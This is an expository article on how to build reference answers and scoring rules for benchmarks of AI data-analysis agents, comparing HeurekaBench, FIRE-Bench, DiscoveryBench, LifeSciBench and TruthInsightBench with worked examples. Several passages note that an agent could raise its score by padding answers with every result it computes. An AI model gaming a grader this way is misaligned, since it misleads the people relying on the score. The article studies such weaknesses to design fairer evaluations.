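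Many-analyst studies address this by giving several teams the same data and hypothesis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, summarise three well-known ones:

- 29 teams with one soccer dataset disagreed about the size of an effect and whether it was statistically significant.
- 73 teams testing a hypothesis about social policy disagreed about the direction of the effect.
- 164 teams testing six hypotheses about financial markets differed from each other by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

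Some of this disagreement comes from vague questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst study in epidemiology, cites a later reanalysis of the soccer study that found four different interpretations of its research question. A clearer question might have removed much of the spread. The 73-team study is harder to explain this way, because its researchers couldn't trace 95% of the variation to any identifiable decision. Their report, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, stresses that small decisions about cleaning and modelling data can add up even when nobody has an incentive to exaggerate.

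The most useful figures for building a grader come from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the data for each claim. The reanalyses matched the original effect size to within 0.05 on a standard scale in 34% of cases, and to within 0.20 in 57%. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

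If those researchers had been taking a benchmark, a grader that required the published number would have failed two-thirds of their answers, and one that checked only the conclusion would have failed about a quarter. This is a strong reason to grade conclusions instead of exact estimates, but even then a perfect score may be a poor target. The 24% is also a reason for a judge to distinguish an answer that the data is inconclusive from a claim that the effect runs the other way. These studies come from the social and behavioural sciences, so the rates in single-cell biology could be quite different.

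Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) report that their language-model system reached the original conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for the human reanalysts. Gao and Xiao describe this work as recovering results from papers' methods sections and raw data. A system given the original method has fewer chances to diverge from it, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the system is the better analyst.

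#### AI agents disagree too

Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. On trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice to measure volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. Both measures are reasonable, but a rising share price increases dollar volume even if the number of shares traded stays the same.

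For market efficiency, the direction of the answer depended on one measurement choice. Some agents measured how strongly each price change predicts the next and kept the sign of that relationship, while others used its absolute value. The first group's median estimate was a fall of 0.6% a year, and the second group's was a rise of 1.6%. Grading against a single reference answer would mark one group or the other wrong.

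Running many agents and taking the most common answer may not settle such cases, because agreement among agents can reflect a shared habit. Different models had stable preferences for particular measures, and the agents as a whole explored fewer options than human teams do. Written reviews by other AI models left the spread of answers almost unchanged. The spread shrank sharply only after the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, and Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation.

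Prompts can shift the answers as well. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given different personas reached divergent, often opposing, conclusions from the same data in four fields, including biology. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports similar shifts even among analyses that a judge had approved, so screening out bad analyses is not enough to leave a single answer.

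A better use of agents is to run the alternative analyses. In Gao and Xiao's main method, one agent lists the choices open to an analyst, a second rejects invalid ones, a third runs every remaining combination and a fourth reviews the code. They tried this on ten published studies from a management journal, for tens of dollars each. In one study, every valid combination gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% of those effects were statistically significant. In another, 22% of the combinations gave the published direction, and none of those results was significant. The first finding could support a question about direction, but the second shouldn't be used as a reference answer. The method's weakness is that an agent also decides which choices are valid, so a builder would want an expert to check that list.

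### Findings that don't replicate

Replication tests a claim on new data, unlike reproduction, which uses the original data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the largest recent replication project, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers. The project found a statistically significant effect in the original pattern for 55.1% of the claims, and for 49.3% of the papers after adjusting for papers with several claims. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

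A replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original study in some way that matters, so a success rate of about half does not mean that half of published findings are false. The rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures.

Evidence from biology is thinner. The New York Times (2026) describes an earlier project that repeated 50 cancer experiments on animals and human cells and found that fewer than half of the results held up. Anthropic gives an example from diabetes research, in which a 2011 paper reported that a genetic variant predicts how patients respond to the drug metformin. The result held in two groups of patients, but a year later a study of people with pre-diabetes found no effect. A 2012 analysis that pooled five groups then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A benchmark's reference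 answer would have depended on which of these papers its builders chose.

#### Using failed replications as questions

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes failed replications. In 20 of its 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences, human replicators found that the new data met criteria they had set in advance, and in the other 19 it did not. The criteria typically require a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The agent receives the original paper and a claim, searches for suitable new data, plans and runs an analysis, and decides whether the criteria are met. The researchers supply the replication data for the analysis so that a failed search doesn't ruin the later steps.

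The reference answer is the human team's verdict, which covers only whether a particular test succeeded on particular data. That makes it easier to defend than "the claim is true", but another definition of success could change some of the verdicts.

The near-even split also prevents an agent from scoring well by trusting every paper. An agent that always answered "criteria met" would get 51% here, but 100% on a benchmark made only of successful replications. Nguyen and colleagues average their main outcome measure over the two classes, which lowers that agent's score further. They count inconclusive answers as wrong, so an agent gains nothing by giving one. This suits a test with clear criteria, but would be harsh when the evidence is unclear.

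The final verdict needs its own score because an agent can evidently produce a report that closely resembles the human one and still reach the wrong conclusion. In the initial tests, which used models that are now old, a judge also graded how well each agent interpreted its results, on a scale the researchers converted to 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini scored 87 for interpretation but got 49% of the verdicts right. GPT-5 scored 91 and got 77% right.

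The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces a further benchmark on robustness, which will test how agents handle data that researchers can analyse in several equally justifiable ways.

### Choosing facts that someone can verify

BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's set of questions about verifiable properties of the data, avoids most of these problems. Some of the answers are facts the experimenters controlled, such as which gene they disabled, and others come from a separate measurement. For example, in one question the agent has to identify the virus infecting a patient from RNA sequencing data, and the reference answer comes from a PCR test of the same sample. The agent can use any method, because the reference answer doesn't depend on how someone analysed the sequencing data.

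A verified fact may still be impossible to recover from the dataset, so question writers had to submit a notebook showing that the data contains the relevant signal. Producing this notebook is easier than solving the question from scratch, because the writers already knew the answer and could look for evidence of it. For a disabled gene, they might check whether its activity is lower in the altered samples.

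Anthropic then had up to five experts attempt each question. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions. Anthropic removed four of the remaining 27 after further checks found they were broken, which left 23 that no expert on the panel had solved. A low score on these 23 is hard to interpret, because a notebook can show that a signal exists without showing that anyone could find it unaided. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in the April 2026 results, solved 30% of them on average. When a model names the same gene or virus as the reference answer from the data alone, that supports the reference answer, because the model would be unlikely to match a wrong one by chance.

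## Scoring an answer against the reference

Once builders have a reference answer they trust, they need a scoring rule to turn the judge's findings into a number. BixBench marks each answer right or wrong, HeurekaBench uses a scale from 1 to 5, FIRE-Bench calculates precision, recall and F1, and DiscoveryBench uses its own "hypothesis match score". The same answer can score very differently under these rules, mainly because they vary in how they treat missing facts, hedged facts and extra findings.

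In the invented answer about the anti-inflammatory drug, the agent got two of the four reference facts right and gave figures, hedged the one about collagen with "probably", and missed the rise in regulatory T cells. It also added two findings that the reference doesn't cover.

### Right or wrong

The judge compares the answer with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The benchmark score is the share of 1s:

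accuracy = right answers / all questions

This suits BixBench because its questions typically have one short answer. Panigrahi and colleagues quote a question about how many microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) remain significant after a standard correction for running many tests. The answer is a single count, so the builder only has to decide how close a figure must be to pass.

The rule works less well for a conclusion made of several facts. The invented answer gets a 0, the same as a blank page, because it leaves out the T cells. The rule also becomes harsher as the reference includes more facts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of getting each fact right will pass 80% of one-fact questions but only 41% of four-fact questions (0.8⁴). Two benchmarks can therefore give the same agent very different scores because one has more facts in each reference answer.

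Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind with *AstaBench*, a suite of 11 benchmarks for research agents. In two of the benchmarks, an agent must take a small computing project from an idea to a written report. The best agents completed about 70% of the steps on average, but none completed every step in more than about 5% of projects. The researchers point out that an agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

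### HeurekaBench's five-point scale

HeurekaBench's judge is GPT-4o, which the prompt casts as a professor grading a PhD student. The prompt sets out these steps:

1. List the atomic facts in the reference answer.
2. Label each fact according to how the agent's answer covers it. A fact is *present* if the answer has the right meaning and backs it with evidence from the dataset. It is *partial* if the meaning is right but the support is vague, hedged or apparently recalled from general knowledge. Otherwise it is *missing* or *incorrect*.
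3. Look for statements that contradict the reference, such as the opposite direction of change or the wrong cell type.
4. Turn the labels into a score.

| Score | What the answer needs |
|---|---|
| 5 | All facts present and no contradictions |
| 4 | Most facts present and none incorrect |
| 3 | Some facts present, with others partial or missing; minor contradictions allowed |
| 2 | No facts present, but some partial |
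| 1 | All facts missing, most facts incorrect, major contradictions, or a statement that the agent can't answer |

The labels for the invented answer are present, missing, partial and present, so it scores 3. If the agent had also reported the rise in regulatory T cells with a figure, three of the four facts would be present and the score would be 4.

The judge ignores extra findings unless they contradict the reference. Panigrahi and colleagues chose this rule because an agent may discover something true that the paper doesn't mention. The rule also lets an agent raise its score by reporting everything it measures. The prompt partly guards against this by telling the judge to downgrade a fact that appears only in a long list without evidence. But an agent that tests 30 cell types and reports a direction and p-value for each has supplied evidence, and it will probably cover all four facts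 without saying which results matter.

The scale also makes little distinction between leaving a fact out and getting it wrong. Suppose the agent had reported that regulatory T cells fall. The judge would label that fact incorrect, but the answer could still score 3 if the judge considered the contradiction minor. It would score 1 if the judge considered the contradiction major. The prompt doesn't explain the difference between minor and major contradictions.

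A short reference limits which scores an answer can get. If the reference has one fact, the answer can only get 5, 2 or 1, because it can't contain "some" or "most" of a single fact. If the reference has two facts, a score of 4 is practically impossible, since one out of two isn't "most". The average score therefore depends partly on how many facts the references contain.

Averages on this scale also need care because the lowest score is 1. The best average in the paper, 2.58 for the agent Biomni with Claude Sonnet 4, is therefore 40% of the way up the scale, not 52%. The steps between scores also differ in meaning. In one experiment, a second model reviewed the agent's work at the end of each run and suggested improvements. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the average rose from 2.04 to 2.49. About four-fifths of that gain came from the 30 answers that had scored worst, whose average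 rose from 1.32 to 1.91. This is still below 2, the score for an answer with no fully supported fact. A few of these answers may have improved a lot, but much of the gain could have come from useless answers becoming vague ones.

Another weakness is that the prompt tells the judge to output only the final number, so nobody can see which facts it labelled present or whether it followed the steps. This is easy to fix, and a builder who borrows this scale should ask for the labels as well. The prompt also asks for an integer, but the scores aren't always whole. Four answers in the same experiment averaged 4.55, which is impossible if all four scores were whole numbers. G-Eval, the grading method that the researchers adapted, normally weights each possible score by the probability the judge gives it, which would explain the fractions.

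### FIRE-Bench's precision, recall and F1

In FIRE-Bench, a language model (GPT-5.2) splits both the agent's conclusion and the reference text into atomic claims. The same model then decides which of the agent's claims the reference supports. Wang and colleagues calculate three numbers from the result:

precision = agent's claims that match the reference / all the agent's claims

recall = reference claims that the agent found / all reference claims

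F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the agent adds claims that the reference doesn't support, and recall falls when it leaves facts out. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a high F1 by listing everything or by stating only one safe fact.

The invented answer makes five claims. If the judge accepts the hedged claim about collagen, three of them match, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. If the judge rejects it, precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4 and F1 drops to 0.44. The word "probably" could therefore lower the agent's F1 by a third, so the judge's instructions should include a rule for hedged claims.

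When each matching claim pairs off with exactly one reference fact, the formula becomes simpler:

F1 = 2 × matches / (agent's claims + reference facts)

The invented answer has an F1 of 6/9, and every extra claim makes the denominator larger. If the agent adds five more findings outside the reference, precision falls to 3/10 and F1 to 6/14, or 0.43, while the HeurekaBench score stays at 3.

| Version of the answer | Right or wrong | HeurekaBench | FIRE-Bench F1 |
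|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hedged claim accepted | Wrong | 3 | 0.67 |
| Original, hedged claim rejected | Wrong | 3 | 0.44 |
| Five more findings outside the reference | Wrong | 3 | 0.43 |
| Regulatory T cells wrongly reported as falling | Wrong | 3, or 1 if the judge calls it major | 0.60 |
| Regulatory T cells correctly reported as rising, with a figure | Depends on the hedge | 4 | 0.80 |

The last three rows assume that the judge accepts the hedged claim for F1. They also show that F1 penalizes a contradiction and an irrelevant remark equally. Reporting that T cells fall lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.60, and a true sentence about any cell type outside the reference would lower it by the same amount. A reader who cares about errors needs a separate count of contradictions.

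#### Are the extra claims any good?

Whether extra claims deserve a penalty depends on how many are true and relevant. Wang and colleagues sorted four agents' unmatched claims into types. Depending on the agent, 76% to 95% contradicted the published finding or didn't address the question. Only 5% to 11% were plausible alternatives that the original results didn't support, and the rest were overgeneralisations.

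This suggests that the penalty was mostly fair in FIRE-Bench, but it may not be fair in biology. A FIRE-Bench task usually concerns one comparison between experimental conditions. A single-cell dataset contains thousands of genes and dozens of cell types, so an agent can make many more true claims that the paper left out, including unrelated ones.

The instructions to the agent should match the scoring rule. FIRE-Bench's instructions include "provide conclusions at different levels of detail", which encourages the kind of additional claims that lower precision. HeurekaBench's instructions call for all key findings that directly address the question, although its scoring rule wouldn't penalise an agent for including more.

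If extra findings matter less than missing ones, a builder can use the general form of the score:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 2, recall counts for more than precision. The invented answer scores 0.71, and adding the five findings lowers it to 0.58, a smaller fall than the one from 0.67 to 0.43 with β = 1.

Publishing precision and recall alongside F1 also helps. In tests run mostly in August 2025, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the best F1, at 46.7 out of 100, and Codex with GPT-5 was second with 41.9. Codex had slightly higher recall (49.0 to 48.3), but its precision was seven points lower, so it found about as much of the reference as Claude Code but included more unsupported claims. Readers can't calculate average F1 from average precision and recall, though. Claude Code's averages would give an F1 of 50.1, higher than the 46.7 obtained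 by averaging F1 over separate runs.

### DiscoveryBench's hypothesis match score

Majumder and colleagues describe a finding as a relationship between variables in a context, and their scoring rule follows the same structure. A judge, originally a preview version of GPT-4, does the following:

1. It splits the agent's hypothesis and the reference into parts, each with its own context, such as "for men over the age of 30".
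2. It pairs up parts whose contexts mean the same thing. The overlap gives a context F1.
3. For each pair, it counts the variables on each side and the variables they share, which gives a variable F1.
4. It also compares the relationships in each pair. The agent gets 100 if they are the same, 50 if its version is broader than the reference but includes it, and 0 otherwise.

The score combines these, on a scale from 0 to 100:

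HMS = context F1 × mean over matched pairs of (variable F1 × relationship score)

The invented answer doesn't fit this rule well, because all four facts share one context (patients after treatment), and the judge uses contexts to decide which parts to compare. A follow-up study of the same drug works better:

| | Reference | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First part | In patients under 50, the macrophage share falls in proportion to the dose and the length of treatment | In patients under 50, the macrophage share depends on the dose |
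| Second part | In patients over 50, it doesn't change with the dose | In smokers, it rises with the dose |

One of the two contexts matches on each side, so context F1 is 0.5. In the matched pair, the reference has three variables (macrophage share, dose and length of treatment). The agent names two of them and no wrong ones, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. "Depends on" is broader than "falls in proportion to", so the relationship scores 50. The result is:

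0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20

The component scores are multiplied, so an answer with components at 50%, 50% and 80% scores 20, although their average is 60. An agent that gets 80% on all three components scores only 51. If any component is zero, the whole score is zero. In the original tests, the best model scored above zero on both context and the combination of variables and relationship in only 44.2% of tasks, so more than half of its answers scored zero.

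#### What the formula rewards

If each part of the agent's answer matches at most one part of the reference and vice versa, the number of matched pairs appears in both factors and cancels out:

HMS = 2 × sum over matched pairs of (variable F1 × relationship score) / (agent's parts + reference's parts)

In the example, this is 2 × 40 / 4, which is again 20. The score is therefore close to FIRE-Bench's F1, except that each match earns partial credit instead of a full point. The formula also means that finding the right context earns nothing by itself. If the agent had discussed patients over 50 instead of smokers but got the relationship wrong, context F1 would double to 1, the mean over the pairs would halve, and the score would still be 20. Extra findings lower the score as much as they do in FIRE-Bench. Five more findings in contexts that the reference doesn't mention would reduce the score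 from 20 to about 9.

The relationship scale rewards caution, which is slightly odd. The judge's instructions rank relationships by specificity, from "there exists a relationship" through "positive relationship" to "positive AND linear". An answer broader than the reference gets half marks, but no option covers a more specific one. If the reference states only that a relationship is positive and the agent correctly adds that it is linear, the judge has to choose between full marks and none.

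Vague answers score well when the question already supplies the context and variables. For the DiscoveryBench question about socioeconomic status and college completion, the reply "the effect differs between women and men" names the right variables and could earn 50 points without identifying which effect is larger. The reply "the effect is larger for women" is correct, but a strict judge might also give it 50 because it is broader than the reference, which gives both effects to four decimal places.

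*PersonaScienceBench* points out that this score measures agreement with the reference, not whether the agent carried out its analysis correctly. The same is true of FIRE-Bench's F1 and of a right-or-wrong grade. HeurekaBench's judge does look for evidence from the data, but only in the wording of the answer.

### What counts as one fact

HeurekaBench's prompt explicitly weights all facts equally, and FIRE-Bench's formula has the same effect. But researchers seldom consider all their findings equally important. If the rise in regulatory T cells was the invented study's main result, the agent missed it and still scored 3 out of 5, or 0.67. In FIRE-Bench, a minor detail from a caption can count as much as the central trend.

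One remedy is to give each fact a weight w and a credit c (1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 otherwise):

score = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

With equal weights, the invented answer gets 2.5/4, or 0.63. If the T-cell fact has a weight of 3 and each other fact has a weight of 1, it gets 2.5/6, or 0.42. The weights are a matter of judgment, so an expert should fix them before any agent takes the test. Otherwise, a builder could adjust them until a favourite agent wins.

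Equal weighting also treats the facts as independent, which they often aren't. Three of the four invented facts concern shares of cells, and shares add up to 100%. If an agent misclassifies a large group of endothelial cells, the shares of several cell types will change, so it can get two or three facts wrong through a single mistake.

The number of claims depends on how finely the judge splits the text. The invented answer includes the sentence "They fall from 18% to 7% of cells", which could be one claim or three (the fall, the starting share and the final share). If the judge splits all three sentences with figures this way, the answer contains 11 claims instead of five. The reference has no figures, so the additional claims match nothing, and the agent's F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.40 because it gave precise figures.

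HeurekaBench's scale has a similar problem. The reference answer on neuroblastoma reports that two tumour-cell populations shrink and three grow. Suppose an agent reports four of these five changes, with figures, but omits one of the increases. A judge that counts five facts finds most of them present and gives a 4. A judge that counts two facts, "these populations shrink" and "these populations grow", finds one present and one partial and gives a 3. Both counts leave out the vague remark about mesenchymal cells. Under the prompt, the judge lists the facts again for each answer, so it can grade two agents against different lists for the same question.

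Wang and colleagues publish three examples in which a person and a program split the same conclusion. They show how much can change:

- In the run on how models use long inputs, the person and the program each listed three claims. The person's third was the slight recovery in accuracy when the relevant document comes last, but the program replaced it with a recommendation to put key content first. The agent could therefore lose credit for part of the U-shape that it had reported.
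- In a run on whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups, the agent found no difference. Both the person and the program turned this into four claims: no group had disproportionately high predictions, the differences were small, they weren't statistically significant, and the outputs were often identical. The published finding goes the other way, so one mistaken conclusion could count as four false claims.
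- In the run on self-correction, the person made two claims about the weaker model and the program merged them into one, losing a small improvement on one dataset.

The direction of the comparison also matters. Wang and colleagues count a claim as correct if a reference claim *entails* it, meaning that it must be true if the reference claim is. If the reference claim is "the share falls", a judge applying this rule strictly would accept the vaguer claim "the share changes" but reject the more specific "the share falls from 18% to 7%". HeurekaBench's rubric instead favors specific claims, since it counts a fact without figures or other dataset evidence as only partial. FIRE-Bench's matching also allows for equivalent meanings, which probably lets many specific claims pass, but it would be safer to tell the judge to accept additional detail if it is consistent with the reference.

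A fixed list of reference facts solves only part of this problem, because the judge must still split the agent's answer into claims to calculate precision. The judge's instructions should include examples of what counts as one claim, and should tell it to count the direction of an effect and its supporting figures as a single claim.

### DiscoveryBench results over time

DiscoveryBench has the longest record of published scores among these benchmarks. The best score in the 2024 paper was 24.5, which the researchers round to 25%. The agent that achieved it had up to three attempts and was shown its score after each one. Such feedback would be impossible on a question whose answer is unknown. The best score without feedback was 16.3. The best agent without feedback averaged about 25 in economics and 23 in sociology, but 7 in engineering and 0 in biology.

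In 2025, Bragg and colleagues included DiscoveryBench's 239 test tasks in AstaBench, a suite that covers literature search, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. AstaBench gives agents a standard set of tools and reports what each run costs, because an agent can often improve its score by spending more. Language models grade six of the 11 benchmarks, and programs grade the other five. DiscoveryBench is the only benchmark in the data-analysis category, so it makes up a quarter of the overall score.

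The top DiscoveryBench score in AstaBench was 33.7 (95% confidence interval ±5.1), from ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and running code, using OpenAI's o3 model. The next four systems scored between 28.8 and 33.2, so their order is uncertain. One of them, AstaBench's own Asta v0, cost $0.25 per task, about six times ReAct's $0.04. Switching ReAct from o3 to GPT-4o made a much bigger difference, lowering its score to 13.2.

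Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse (March 2026) reported a score of 37.27 in *Agentics 2.0*. Their system collects evidence from the data tables and a ReAct agent, then combines it into one answer. They used 186 of the 239 tasks, so their score is less directly comparable with 33.7. However, their baseline ReAct agent scored about the same as on AstaBench's leaderboard, so the smaller set is probably not much easier. The gain of 3.6 points is still smaller than AstaBench's margin of error.

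The same paper shows why the components of the score are worth reporting. All the systems did better at identifying contexts and variables than at identifying relationships. Gliozzo and colleagues also tested a version that read the tables directly, without running any statistical code. It was competitive on five of the datasets, most of them small, but solved no problems on three survey datasets with thousands of rows. A good score on small tables therefore doesn't prove that an agent can do statistical analysis.

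Differences of a few points between papers mean little, partly because the papers used different judge models. The judge was a preview of GPT-4 for the 2024 results, GPT-4o for Gliozzo and colleagues, and GPT-5 Mini for *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (July 2026).

These scores also all come from models that have since been overtaken. BioMysteryBench, whose questions have verifiable answers, is a better guide to how well current models analyze data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard on 5 November 2026 with 81.11% accuracy, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were within two points. Current models would probably also score well above 37 on DiscoveryBench, but they are unlikely to reach 80 because the formula multiplies partial credits together and some correct answers will be less specific than the reference.

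### Choosing a rule

**A right-or-wrong grade** is best for questions with one short answer. It also suits longer conclusions that someone plans to act on without checking, since one wrong part may make the whole conclusion useless to them. Each question gives little information, so a benchmark needs many questions to separate two agents. The grade also can't show whether a failing agent is close to passing, though separate partial scores, like those in scBench-Long, can.

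HeurekaBench's scale suits exploratory questions where the reference is probably incomplete and an agent may find true results that it omits. It is a poor choice for training agents because an agent rewarded this way could learn to report every result it can compute. Limiting answer length would help.

**Precision, recall and F1** make sense when the question is narrow enough for the reference to cover nearly everything a good answer would contain. They suit a question about which of five named populations grow after treatment, but not an open-ended one about how the tissue changes. F1 is also safer for training than recall alone because it discourages padding as well as omission.

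**The hypothesis match score** is designed for findings that hold only under certain conditions, such as an effect that differs between age groups. Its components help a developer see whether an agent chose the wrong group, variables or relationship. The total is harder to interpret because an average of 20 can mean that every answer was partly right, like the one in the worked example, or that one in five was perfect and the rest scored zero.

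None of these rules will work well if nobody can decide which findings belong in the reference. In that case, it may be better to grade the evidence behind each claim, as *TruthInsightBench* does.

For a conclusion like the invented example, it is most useful to store the labels that show which reference facts are present, partial, missing or contradicted, and which claims are extra. A program can use those labels to calculate a pass/fail result, a five-point score or an F1, and can recalculate it if someone objects to the scoring rule. If the benchmark stores only a score such as 3, the judge has to read every answer again to apply a new rule.

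## Grading by rubric when no single answer is privileged

In the invented drug study, the agent reports that B cells rise from 2% to 5% of cells, but the paper never mentions B cells. The rise could be a real effect that the researchers left out, or the agent could have mislabelled some cells. Comparing the answer with the reference can't settle the matter, so a benchmark needs a policy for such claims. It can:

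- ignore the claim, as HeurekaBench's judge does unless the claim contradicts the reference, so that a true discovery earns nothing and a false one costs nothing
- penalise the claim, as FIRE-Bench's precision does whether or not the claim is true
- count the claim separately, as Wang and colleagues did when they labelled some of FIRE-Bench's unmatched claims as plausible alternatives to the published finding
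- grade the evidence, by looking at what the agent did to establish the claim.

Wang and colleagues sorted the claims by comparing them with the paper and the question, which makes the separate count less informative. A correct claim that conflicts with a mistaken paper would count as a contradiction, the largest category for three of the four agents, and a claim labeled "alternative" could still be false.

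One FIRE-Bench task shows how examining an agent's experiment, and not just its conclusion, can help a grader. In the study of racial bias in GPT-3.5's medical cost predictions, the original researchers removed every sign of race from each patient's notes and then added back a single label, so the groups differed only in that label. The agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. If an agent then finds no difference, its result is weak evidence against the original finding, because the leftover clues could have masked the label's effect. A grader who compares only the conclusions would miss this flaw.

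### Rubrics written by experts

Another way to avoid depending on one published answer is to have experts list what a good answer should contain. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) does this for 750 life-science tasks, just over half of which come with files such as sequencing data or microscope images. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks and rubrics all had a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task.

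Each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and the judge should be able to mark it from the answer alone. The judge marks the criteria one at a time. Each is worth a number of points, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. An answer passes if it scores at least 70%. Other experts reviewed every task at least twice, partly to check that the question called for what the rubric rewards.

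One task supplies data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue. The model must group the spots on the slide into four clusters, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. The rubric gives 10 points for identifying two clusters as tumour and 10 for noticing that no cluster consists of immune cells. It also gives 3 points for each of five possible drug targets. A model that follows the instructions and argues well for one therapy could therefore score lower than one that names all five targets.

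The weights can also produce odd results. Another task is to judge whether a study in mice provides enough evidence to support an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, and the expert's answer is no. The rubric gives 5 of its 72 points for that verdict and the other 67 for identifying specific weaknesses of the study. An answer that listed every weakness but still called the evidence sufficient could score 93% and pass, while one that reached the right verdict through valid objections the expert hadn't listed could score 7%.

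An expert rubric is therefore still an answer key, though a longer and more flexible one. It can reward reasoning, caveats and several acceptable recommendations, but the B-cell finding would receive no points unless the rubric's writer had thought of it.

The best model in Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-Rosalind, earned an average of 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks it averaged at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time, so its pass rate depends heavily on the 70% threshold. Independent experts scored a sample of answers with the same rubrics to check the judge, but the paper doesn't report how closely they agreed with it, so the judge's reliability is unclear.

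#### Negative criteria and partial credit

Evidence on reliability is better for *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of agents that search the web and write reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. One person drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result independently. They had strong technical backgrounds and chose areas they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in each topic. No language model drafted the criteria, because people who edit a model's draft may stay too close to it.

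Each criterion has a weight w between −5 and +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark something essential or something seriously harmful, and smaller weights mark optional qualities or lesser faults. The judge gives each criterion a mark m of 1, 0.5 (partly satisfied) or 0. The formula resembles the weighted score for atomic facts, but the denominator leaves out the negative weights:

score = sum of (w × m) / sum of the positive weights

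For the invented study, a rubric might give 5 points for the rise in regulatory T cells, 4 for the fall in macrophages, 3 for collagen and 2 for endothelial cells. It might also subtract 4 points if the answer claims the drug cured the patients, which tissue samples can't show. The agent's answer earns 0 + 4 + 1.5 + 2 = 7.5 out of 14, or 0.54. If it had also claimed a cure, its score would be 3.5/14, or 0.25.

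Negative criteria let a rubric writer penalize a particular false claim, whereas F1 penalizes every extra claim. But the writer has to predict the mistake, which is easier for a common overstatement than for an error in labelling B cells.

Nine experts marked 303 reports to test three judge models. Sharma and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the experts using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different verdicts. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when "partly satisfied" counted as "not satisfied", but only 0.53 to 0.57 when it was a separate verdict. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because it is harder to agree when there are three options than when there are two. Still, a builder who wants partial credit would probably do better to split a criterion into smaller yes-or-no criteria.

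The wording of the criteria also made a large difference. Adding short examples raised agreement by one to four points on a 100-point scale. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points, apparently because the new text changed their meaning or emphasis.

### TruthInsightBench

*TruthInsightBench*, published in September 2026, is designed to grade an agent's evidence for whatever it chooses to claim. Its 40 tasks come from 40 studies in ten fields, including astronomy, chemistry and neuroscience. The agent receives a neutral research goal, the data and an explanation of the variables. It isn't told which study the data came from, what the researchers found or how they analysed it. It can report several claims, and a well-supported claim that an effect is absent counts as much as a claim that one exists.

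Before accepting a task, the builders recalculated two of the study's main results from the data. They then repeated each one with a different sample, method and definition of the measurement. These checks show that the data contains something to find, but they also mean that each new task takes considerable work, even without a full answer key.

The judge scores every claim on 29 items in six dimensions. The last column shows what share of the points four agents earned.

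| Dimension | Items | Points | What the judge looks for | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence auditability | 8 | 45 | Data, code, results and claim agree, and the key numbers are reproducible | 78–81% |
| Robustness | 5 | 15 | The claim survives reruns, other samples and other reasonable methods | 9–14% |
| Control testing | 5 | 15 | The agent tested simpler explanations, rival causes and data with no signal | 11–16% |
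| Cross-dataset generalisation | 4 | 10 | The claim holds on independent data, under criteria set in advance | 0–0.4% |
| Novelty | 2 | 10 | The claim comes from the data and adds to the earlier literature | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 5 | The agent specifies a future test and the results that would change its conclusion | 29–33% |

Each item gets a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. A mark of 0.5 requires at least 50% of the listed elements and no conflict that would change the direction of the conclusion. A claim's quality score is the sum of each item's weight times its mark, up to 100. Outside the falsifiability items, an agent gets no credit for recommending a test that it didn't run.

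If the B-cell finding came with correct calculations and a clear record of the analysis, it could earn 45 points for auditability and 10 for novelty. To earn more, the agent would have to test whether the finding is robust. It could repeat the analysis without some patients (3 points), group the cells by another method (3), shuffle the "before" and "after" labels to see how often a rise this large appears by chance (3), or check whether the laboratory processed the two sets of samples differently (2). Confirming the rise in a separate group of patients could earn up to 10 more.

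#### From claims to a task score

The judge merges claims that say the same thing, then takes the quality of the best claim (S1) and the second-best (S2). The task score, limited to the range from 0 to 100, is:

R = 0.60 × S1 + 0.20 × S2 + yield bonus + reference bonus − penalty

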